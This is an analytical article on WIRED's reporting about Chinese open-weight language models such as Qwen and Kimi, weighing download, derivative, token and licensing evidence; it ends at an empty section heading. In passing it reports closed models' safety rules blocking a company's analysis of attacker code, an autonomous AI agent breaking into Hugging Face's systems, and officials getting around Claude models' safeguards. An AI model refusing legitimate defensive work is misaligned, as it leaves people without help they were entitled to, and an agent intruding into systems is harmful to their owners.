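# Will Knight's reporting on Chinese open-weight AI models such as Qwen and Kimi

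## Will Knight's articles and the argument they report

Will Knight covers artificial intelligence as a senior writer at WIRED, an American technology magazine. Since January 2024, part of his reporting has been on Chinese companies that let anyone download their language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Qwen, from Alibaba, and Kimi, from Moonshot AI, are two of the main model families. His articles and other WIRED reports from the same period together make the case that Chinese AI developers are gaining ground on their US rivals by giving models away, while the leading US companies do not offer their best ones for download.

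Knight had written about Chinese technology well before that. He worked at New Scientist, a British weekly, until he joined MIT Technology Review in 2008. His author page there, MIT Technology Review's *Will Knight*, lists articles up to October 2019. One from his last months at the magazine, about a bicycle that rides itself, reported on China's growing skill in AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's *Will Knight*, a profile at Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, he also covered China's AI boom for the magazine. In a 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, he said his beat is often about the power of particular companies, relations between countries and the rights of individuals. He also warned against extrapolating from one impressive thing a machine does, which he had seen people do since the days of Deep Blue,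 IBM's chess computer. Two of his later articles on Chinese models had headlines that named a winner, though at most magazines an editor writes the headline.

### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

A language model consists mainly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers so that others can download, run and modify the model under a licence the developer chooses. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025 in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters.

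A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can study what went into it and could in principle rebuild it. Few models meet that standard. One is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on the computers of its developer or licensed hosts. Customers use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model.

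Journalists and officials often write "open source" when they mean open-weight. *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses the term this way and describes the trade-off for a customer. Closed models are often more capable, but they cost much more and send the customer's data to the company that runs them. A customer that downloads a model can keep its data in-house and adapt the model to that data, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further for a particular use. The result is called a derivative model. People who talk about developers "building on" Qwen or Kimi often mean this kind of adaptation.

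Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and, as Scientific American reported, stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. By 27 July, the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many competing models. Most of them matched Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). If K3 had been closed, new users would have had to wait for Moonshot and its licensed hosts to find more chips.

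Under the licence, a business that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison gave Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

Three Chinese developers besides Alibaba and Moonshot come up throughout the debate. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Z.ai makes the GLM models, and MiniMax publishes models under its own name. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, is by far the largest of the five, and the others are young AI companies. Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, describes Qwen in its review *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* as part of an infrastructure strategy rather than a single flagship product.

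### The articles, January 2024 to March 2026

The WIRED articles appear here through other people's accounts of them and through the events they covered.

The earliest article dates from January 2024, according to its entry on the aggregator Best of AI, *Chinese Startup 01.AI Is Winning the Open Source AI Race* (2024). It was about 01.AI, a Beijing company that Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, had founded in March 2023. In November 2023 the company released Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters. The standard of comparison at the time was Meta's Llama 2. In 01.AI's own tests, reported by The Decoder, Yi-34B did as well as or much better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Falcon-180B, a model more than five times its size. A smaller model needs less hardware to run, which matters to people who want to build something with it.

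Lee himself wrote that China was behind in language models, but that his own model was competitive worldwide. Others had treated the release as part of a contest between nations before Knight's article did. Vice's *China-U.S. AI Arms Race Heats Up* presented it as an early win for China.

When that article appeared, people were already arguing about how much Yi-34B had borrowed from Llama 2, according to the summary by Best of AI. The New York Times reported on 21 February 2024 that 01.AI had built the model on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, replied that the reporters had misread a discussion on Hugging Face and that 01.AI had done nothing unusual. The disagreement depends on the difference between a model's architecture, which is the plan for how its numbers combine, and its weights, which are the numbers themselves. 01.AI used Llama's architecture but trained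 its own weights from scratch on three trillion tokens of text. Yi-34B is therefore not a derivative of Llama 2 in the way a fine-tuned copy would be. Its Chinese engineers still worked to a design that an American company had given away, as Alibaba's did with the first Qwen.

In March 2025, 01.AI stopped training large models from scratch and began selling business systems that run on DeepSeek's models. Chinese companies did go on to lead in open-weight models, as the January 2024 headline suggested, but 01.AI was not one of them.

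DeepSeek-R1 brought the subject from specialist circles to the front pages in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, an issue brief on Chinese open-weight models, recounts how R1's capability and efficiency shocked investors. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies train on, suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Investors feared that if a good model needed fewer chips than everyone had assumed, Nvidia might sell fewer. Close observers had followed DeepSeek's earlier work, and scientists already knew some of its methods, but R1 surprised people in the wider American debate. Because R1 was open-weight, sceptics could download the model and test it themselves.

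Other Chinese releases followed quickly. In July 2025 alone, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai released at least eight open-weight models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and Willison concluded that the best open-weight models available now came from Chinese labs. Willison (2025) reposted a remark that November by Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert guessed that in January most people who loosely followed AI could not have named one Chinese lab, whereas by the autumn DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were becoming household names. He added that some of the labs had begun work on such models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many had needed just six months to come near the best open models. These are two well-informed people's impressions, not measurements, but they show how far opinion had moved before Knight returned to the theme.

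His article of 19 November 2025 called for an open-source "intervention" in the US. Its background included the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American investment in open models, which he had announced in *Towards American Truly Open Models* on Interconnects.

"So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen" followed on 27 December. The accounts of it give little detail. The AI Report's *WIRED Predicts Qwen Will Dominate AI Landscape in 2026* gives the forecast in its title but mentions no evidence for it. An anonymous blog post, *Qwen vs GPT-5* (2025), names Knight as the reporter and adds that he went to Hangzhou, where he saw Qwen running in smart glasses from Rokid. The glasses are a fair example of a separate firm building a product on an open-weight model, but a weaker example of Qwen's reach abroad, since Rokid is a Chinese company and Hangzhou is Alibaba's home city.

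Three other WIRED reports are related, but it is unconfirmed whether Knight wrote them, so they are attributed here to the magazine. One is an analysis of papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, that looked among other things at how often American authors use Qwen. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) described it on 23 January 2026, the day after WIRED published it, and credited no individual writer. The other two, from December 2025 and March 2026, cover Nvidia's decision to develop its own open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* relays the March report, for which Nvidia executives confirmed the company's plans in interviews with WIRED.

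### The argument in three premises

Put in order, the case that runs through these articles has three premises:

1. Developers and researchers increasingly build on Chinese open-weight models.
2. The leading US companies keep their best models closed.
3. A country gains influence over AI when others build on its models.

It would follow that China is gaining on the US in a way that a ranking of the most capable models would not show. The numbered form is a reconstruction, not Knight's wording. Knight, or whoever wrote his headlines, asserted that the US needs an open-source intervention and that 2026 would be Qwen's year. The claim about influence comes most clearly from Lambert. Nvidia's executives vouched only for their own company's plans.

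The argument does not depend on Chinese models being the best, so pointing out that Claude or GPT still outscores Qwen does not refute it. In mid-2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* that America had the best models and infrastructure. But he thought it was losing its say over the directions of AI that take shape in open-source and academic work, because the most notable open models and datasets were coming from China.

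The claim that people "build on" Chinese models covers several activities. A programmer may download a model and never use it, send it millions of requests through a host, fine-tune it for a product, or run experiments on it for a paper. These activities show up in different data, which may not agree. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported one case of heavy use. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that his company, 8090, had moved many of its workloads to Kimi K2 because it performed better and cost far less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He did not mention openness. He was running Kimi on Groq, an American host, so Groq billed him for the computing, not Kimi's developer, Moonshot.

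The premise about US companies covers only their best models, so OpenAI or Google can release a small open-weight model and keep its strongest one closed without contradicting the premise. Nvidia is harder to fit in because it is a leading US company that publishes its models, although it makes its money from chips and gains when more people have models to run. The contrast between the two countries also depends on the unstated assumption that Chinese companies publish their best work. A Chinese developer that releases its middling models but sells access to its top one is doing much the same as an American rival might.

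The argument depends mostly on influence, but those who cite it do not all mean the same thing. Lambert means influence over research. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, means industrial strength. She describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, and the improvements lead to more adoption. The loop works only if the developer gains something from people who use its models elsewhere, such as published improvements, bug reports, job applicants or customers for its cloud service. Someone who only downloads and uses the weights contributes none of these.

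Llama's history counts against the premise. In 2023 Meta had much of the influence now attributed to Alibaba, and Chinese companies were among those following Llama's design. Two years later Willison ranked Llama well behind the Chinese models. According to The AI Report's summary, the December article itself used Llama as an example of how quickly a model can fade from view. Qwen's popularity in 2026 may not bring Alibaba lasting influence either, unless it can keep its users in some way that Meta could not.

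## How widely Chinese open models are used

The argument's first premise, that developers and researchers built more on Chinese open-weight models through 2025 and 2026, is correct. Qwen leads by a wide margin in downloads and derivative models, and Chinese models now process more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter. But Qwen is absent from the top of OpenRouter's ranking, and the companies that lead there have far fewer downloads, so both the size of China's lead and the company that holds it depend on the measure used.

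### What each measure counts

Hugging Face counts a download each time software requests a model's files, as Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of how people use open language models. An automated test can add many downloads by fetching the same small model whenever a programmer changes some code. A company that downloads the weights once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one.

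The count of derivative models relies on tags that uploaders can add on Hugging Face to name the original model. It leaves out models that companies fine-tune and keep private, and it can include copies that were only compressed or converted to another file format. Lambert and Brand exclude the conversions and any derivative with five or fewer downloads.

OpenRouter's token counts measure use directly, but only on one service. They exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The number of tokens needed for the same work also varies between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash generated about 89,000 tokens per task, against about 62,000 for its predecessor, according to 宋's *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑*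 (2026) in China's National Business Daily. At those rates, a customer who switched to the new model would generate more than 40% more tokens for the same work.

These measures can diverge widely. Suppose 50,000 people each download a small model, Sparrow, to a laptop and process a million tokens with it in a month. In the same month, twenty hosting companies each download a very large model, Whale, and process 150 billion tokens each. A quarter of Whale's tokens go through OpenRouter.

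| | Sparrow | Whale |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 50,000 | 20 |
| Tokens processed | 50 billion | 3 trillion |
| Tokens OpenRouter counts | 0 | 750 billion |

Download counts can misrepresent how much a model is used. In a hypothetical comparison, Sparrow has 2,500 times as many downloads as Whale, but Whale is used for 60 times as much work. A reader of Interconnects raised this problem with real models, saying that one download of Kimi K2 by a cloud company could represent far more use than thousands of hobbyists trying out a small Qwen.

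### Downloads and derivative models

In January 2026, news outlets reported that Qwen had reached 700 million downloads on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) cited the Qwen team, while Lahiri's *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* (2026) cited AIBase, a consultancy that had used Hugging Face's data. The number is credible because Lambert and Brand, who collect the data themselves, put Qwen's total at 942.1 million by March, including 153.6 million downloads in February.

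Both January reports added that Qwen's downloads in December 2025 exceeded those of the next eight developers combined. Lambert and Brand again give similar figures, 87.5 million for Qwen and 61.3 million for the eight. But the eight do not include Google, whose models drew nearly twice as many downloads as Meta's in the first part of 2026.

By August the reported download figure was 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, a Bloomberg story (Rai, 2026), gave this as the total for the past six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, gave it as the total to date across all platforms and put Qwen's 2026 downloads on Hugging Face at about 2.045 billion. The second version fits the earlier data better. Adding 2.045 billion to January's 700 million gives about 2.75 billion on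 Hugging Face, which leaves a plausible remainder for other platforms such as ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site.

The most quoted figure for China as a whole is 41% of downloads, from the spring review by Hugging Face (2026). It covers the year to February 2026, when American models had 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported just over 44% for China among popular new models in 2025. Lambert and Brand count only language models, going back to November 2023, and attribute 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads to Chinese models, or 56%. China ranks first in all three counts, but whether it has a majority depends on which models and dates are included.

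Much of Qwen's lead comes from models small enough to run on a laptop. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads.

Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three-quarters of the figure for the entire Qwen family. It is an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a search engine can compare passages.

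Lambert and Brand try to correct for size and age with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric. They divide a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the tenth-highest count for models of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads of model m after t days, and C₁₀ is the tenth-place count in its size class b. A score above 1 means the model has beaten the tenth-place count. Although China leads in total downloads, some large American models do very well on this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.31 after 180 days and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 10.96 after 60, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.64 after a week to 9.55 after 90 days, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 5.85 after 90 days.

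Derivatives are stronger evidence, because someone has to use a model to make one. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, which is 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models. Alibaba told Bloomberg there were more than 300,000, presumably using a looser definition.

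Some of these derivatives are format conversions. The August report found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Even on Lambert and Brand's stricter count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. New Qwen derivatives also appeared at a steady rate of 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026, so they were not just a response to launches.

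### Tokens and spending

*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. According to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of all use on OpenRouter, including use of closed models, in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Lambert and Brand, who count only the most-used open models, put China's share at 72.7% in January 2026.

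The higher figure of 61%, reported for the whole of OpenRouter for mid-2026, comes from one week's data published on 24 February 2026 and covers only the ten most-used models. According to Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, those ten models processed 8.7 trillion tokens that week, of which Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion. OpenRouter handled about 12.1 trillion tokens in all, so the Chinese models in the top ten had about 44% of the total. Any Chinese models further down the ranking would add to that share.

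The week was also unusual because MiniMax M2.5, in first place, had nearly tripled its traffic, helped by two programming tools that had been offering it free. Chinese models later lost the lead, and their unbroken run of weeks ahead of American models began only in late April.

By the autumn, the true share had risen to match the reported one. For the week to 1 November, DoNews' *周Token消耗榜*, a weekly Chinese column on the rankings, reported 116.5 trillion tokens for Chinese models, 75% of the top twenty's total and 60% of everything OpenRouter processed. American models in the top twenty had another 20% of the overall total, so the Chinese share was between 60% and 80%. Three weeks later, Yicai Global reported 111.16 trillion tokens for the six Chinese models in the top nine, out of 210 trillion overall, which put the Chinese share at 53% or more. OpenRouter's total traffic had grown about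 29-fold in a year.

The Chinese models in OpenRouter's ranking processed 165.94 trillion tokens in the last week of November, according to 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026), an AI-written notice on a Chinese finance site. One DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, accounted for 100 trillion of them, so the Chinese lead on OpenRouter now comes largely from DeepSeek.

Some of this use is free. OpenCode, another programming tool, said that DeepSeek V4 Flash processed 8 trillion tokens on its platform on 1 August, 5 trillion of them from free trials, according to 界面新闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*. A free offer can double a model's apparent popularity. When MiniMax began charging for M3.1 Flash in October, the model's weekly traffic on OpenRouter fell from 13.7 trillion tokens to 6.23 trillion.

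The ranking changes when usage is measured by spending instead of tokens. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of customer spending there. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on software implementation, the largest task category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on the Chinese state portal China.org.cn.

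Price explains much of the gap. In February, a million output tokens cost $1.10 from MiniMax M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6, more than twenty times as much. Customers evidently still pay the higher price for some work. The price difference matters less for the premise than for a claim about profits, because developers who choose a model for its low price still build on it.

### Qwen in research papers

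In a January 2026 analysis, WIRED used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to read 5,290 NeurIPS papers. It found 141 with both US and Chinese co-authors, just under 3%. Llama appeared in 106 papers with Chinese authors, and Qwen in 63 with US authors.

The counts show that researchers in China and the US use each other's models, and that Americans at a leading conference work with Qwen, but not how common this is. Turning 63 into a rate would require the total number of papers with US authors, and comparing Qwen with Llama would require the number of those that used Llama. A joint paper by a Chinese and an American group that uses Qwen counts among the 63 even if the Chinese group chose the model, and the 141 joint papers could in principle account for all 63. A model may also "appear" in a paper only because the authors compared their own with it. The papers were also somewhat old, since authors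 had to submit them in May 2025, a few weeks after the release of Qwen3.

A broader count, of AI research papers, shows Qwen gaining on Llama but still behind. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), an automatically generated report, is based on a search of the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers posted up to 24 August 2026. The share mentioning Qwen rose from 0.10% at the start of 2024 to 1.52% in the second quarter of 2026. Llama's share peaked at 2.66% in late 2024. In the incomplete third quarter of 2026, it was 1.92%, against 1.30% for Qwen. Researchers often name the model they used only in the body of a paper, so a search of abstracts misses much of the use of both models. The results are still a useful check on counts of derivative models, in which Qwen overtook Llama long ago.

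### Companies that use Chinese models and companies that cannot

Soon after Qwen3 came out, Lambert argued that people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. Willison relayed this point in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. The concern applies even when a company runs the model on its own computers, where the weights cannot send anything back to the developer. The developers do not publish their training data, so nobody can rule out that a model will put a security hole in the code it writes, and a compliance department can reject the model without proof of one.

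Lambert gave no figure for the companies affected, and his later data show Qwen's share still climbing. Such rules are compatible with that growth if most of it comes from individuals, researchers and young companies, which have fewer of them to follow.

The evidence of use by American firms comes mainly from that end of the market. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, said that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms", meaning work in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that about 80% of startups with open-source AI systems run Chinese models. This is an investor's estimate, not a survey result, and it covers only startups with open-source systems, though people sometimes repeat it as a figure for all startups. Chamath Palihapitiya's company 8090 moved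 much of its work to Kimi K2.

American AI developers also use Chinese models. Hugging Face's August report found that most American releases above 100 billion parameters build on them. The company also reported using one itself after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. It first tried to analyse the attacker's code with leading closed models, but their safety rules blocked the request. It then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it chose because it could run the model on its own machines.

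There is much less evidence of how widely big companies use Chinese open models. More than 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but an account does not show which models a company uses.

### The forecast about Qwen

A WIRED article from December 2025 predicted that 2026 would be "all about Qwen". The prediction was right for models that people download and modify. In the first part of the year, Qwen had nearly five times as many downloads on Hugging Face as Google's models, and it became the usual starting point for new derivatives.

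Other Chinese companies led the OpenRouter rankings in 2026. In July, the top five models came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the week of 5 to 11 October, they came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). In mid-November, six of the top nine models were Chinese, with two from DeepSeek and one each from Z.ai, Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026).

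Rankings of single models may understate Qwen's use by a good deal. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, so Qwen's traffic is spread over many entries, and OpenRouter doesn't count use by people who run the small versions on their own machines. Even so, Qwen is unlikely to have dominated OpenRouter in 2026, because a single DeepSeek model was processing nearly a third of all tokens there by late November.

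## Whether Chinese developers are open and US developers closed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, as the second premise holds. But the premise is less accurate as a contrast between China and the US. Moonshot publishes its strongest models, while Alibaba withheld some of its own, and by December 2026 several large American companies were also publishing capable open-weight models.

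### Kimi from K2 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K3. It released K2, which has one trillion parameters, in July 2025. K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, followed in November, and K2.5 in January 2026. K3, launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training after the initial learning from text. Most of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training favours what worked. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. It released them that day, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next morning that they were on Hugging Face.

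For those twelve days, K3.1 Pro was a closed model. Customers could reach it only through Moonshot's apps and API, as with K3 for its first ten days. Moonshot therefore has a short period to sell each new model without competition from other hosts.

Kimi models use a mixture-of-experts design. The network contains many groups of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. As a result, K2 uses only 32 billion of its one trillion parameters at a time, and K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion.

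The design saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up about 2.8 terabytes. Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a top-end desktop computer, has at most 512 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take six of them. Most people who use Kimi therefore depend on a company that hosts it. Smaller models fit on ordinary hardware but are somewhat less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the maker of the Firefox browser, compares models on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 below.

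### How K3 ranked, and who needs a separate licence

K3's first independent results came from Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers there preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, the work of building the parts of a website or app that users see. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The votes came within hours of the launch and reflect first impressions more than reliability.

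K3 was weaker in other kinds of work. Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional tasks such as reports and analyses, by Mozilla's account. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

Graders would thus be expected to prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63 times in 100. The gap was much larger in a British and American government test of cyberattack ability, where K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

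K3's licence requires a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue, a rule that mainly affects hosting companies. The companies best equipped to run K3 for others must therefore negotiate with Moonshot first, which gives Moonshot a chance to ask for a share of what they earn. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page shows that K3.1 Pro also has its own licence rather than a standard open-source one.

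### Why a company gives weights away

Publishing a model's weights can help a company that is short of chips, as Moonshot was after K3's launch. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at Brookings, told Scientific American that it lets such a company draw on computing capacity that others have already paid for. Moonshot loses little, because it could not have served the customers it turned away, and K3 reaches more users. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and API access to the customers it has room for.

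Moonshot had promised the weights at launch, before it ran short of computing capacity, so the rush of subscribers cannot have prompted the decision. Chips were already scarce because US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Chan said that Chinese labs talk about this constraint all the time. He thought the controls made publishing weights more attractive but did not fully explain why the labs do it. If he is right, Moonshot should have less reason to publish as it gets more chips, because other hosts would then be taking customers it could have served.

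Chinese companies also have political support for publishing their weights, whatever their commercial reasons. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing".

Most of the other large companies that publish weights make their money elsewhere. Alibaba and Amazon rent out cloud computing, Nvidia sells chips and Meta sells advertising, so a free model can help their main business, or at least not harm it. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that cheap open models of nearly the same quality would turn models into a commodity and ruin their margins. How a company makes money explains whether it publishes weights at least as well as its nationality does. Moonshot fits this explanation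 less well, since it sells access to its models and also gives the weights away. Its lack of chips partly explains why.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before the release. A developer that sells access to a closed model can instead leave hacking skills in and refuse some requests, or limit who may use those skills.

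### Alibaba's closed models

Alibaba has been less consistent about openness than Moonshot. Qwen's lead researcher, Lin Junyang, left in March 2026, and the company kept some of its top models closed, but it had also done this before he left. In September 2025, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only through its own services, while publishing smaller Qwen models for download. OpenAI and Google divide their models in much the same way.

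Withholding the weights of Alibaba's best model did not hurt Qwen's popularity, because small models account for much of Qwen's lead in downloads. Developers who built on Qwen in that period were using a Chinese open-weight model, as the first premise holds, but not Alibaba's best one.

Alibaba later published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which brought its practice closer to Moonshot's. That release doesn't commit Alibaba to publishing its next top model, and other Chinese companies may also become more selective. In early December, EconoTimes described a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers by how they compare with the best open and closed systems. Models in the lowest tier can be released publicly under stated conditions. The document's origin is unconfirmed, but such a rule would make the strongest models the hardest to publish.

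### American open-weight models

OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models. The larger has about 120 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of K2's total, and people downloaded it heavily for a model of its size. But it was never OpenAI's best model, and Google's open models aren't Google's best either, so both companies fit the premise that US developers keep their best models closed.

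Meta has changed direction twice. It did more than any other company to popularise open-weight language models with Llama, then launched its next family, Muse Spark, as a closed product in 2026. On 15 October it published the weights of one version, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active per token. Chen (2026) called this a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. The reversal was partial, because Meta planned to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it had recently launched, closed, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

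The conditions in Chen's title are commercial limits in the licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promises free use to "many developers", so Meta, like Moonshot, reserves the right to charge some. Meta also adapted the model to run on two of the Mac Studios described above, so running it on one's own hardware is far easier than with K3.1 Pro, though still expensive.

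In March 2026, The Decoder relayed a WIRED report that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open models, the largest reported commitment. Nvidia's Nemotron models are popular for their size, but the spending does not guarantee a model that can compete with Kimi. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published its first model, Inkling, on 15 July, two days before Moonshot unveiled K3.

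The strongest American open-weight model so far is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. Amazon compared it with other models on twelve benchmarks, running some of the tests itself and taking other scores from public leaderboards. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks at the first attempt, ahead of Inkling 2 Small with 67.3%, Muse Spark Open with 56.6% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with 3.7%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%.

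Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Amazon's Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks, but Ergo did better on all three of Amazon's private ones. Amazon argues that its private tasks are the more objective measure because it kept their data out of training. That guards against a model having seen the answers, but Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses and had good reason to build Ergo for that sort of work. The public results are therefore the better guide for anyone else.

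By December 2026, some American companies were publishing their models, so "American companies are closed" was too broad. But the American companies with the most capable models still do not publish them, and the models that other American companies publish are less capable than Moonshot's. The open releases are also not fully open. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

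### The access restrictions of June 2026

For part of June 2026, the US government decided who could use two of the leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on 9 June. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company that week to block foreign access, after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the order covered use by foreign nationals and that Anthropic complied by taking both models offline.

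The department reviewed the security concerns and had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The episode lasted less than three weeks, but it gave companies outside the United States a practical reason to want weights they could keep, because an order to a developer cannot switch off a copy already running on a customer's own machines.

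Only those who run the model themselves have that protection. A European company that uses Kimi through an American host could lose access if the US government gave the host a similar order, and few companies can run a model of Kimi's size on their own.

### How far the best open models are behind

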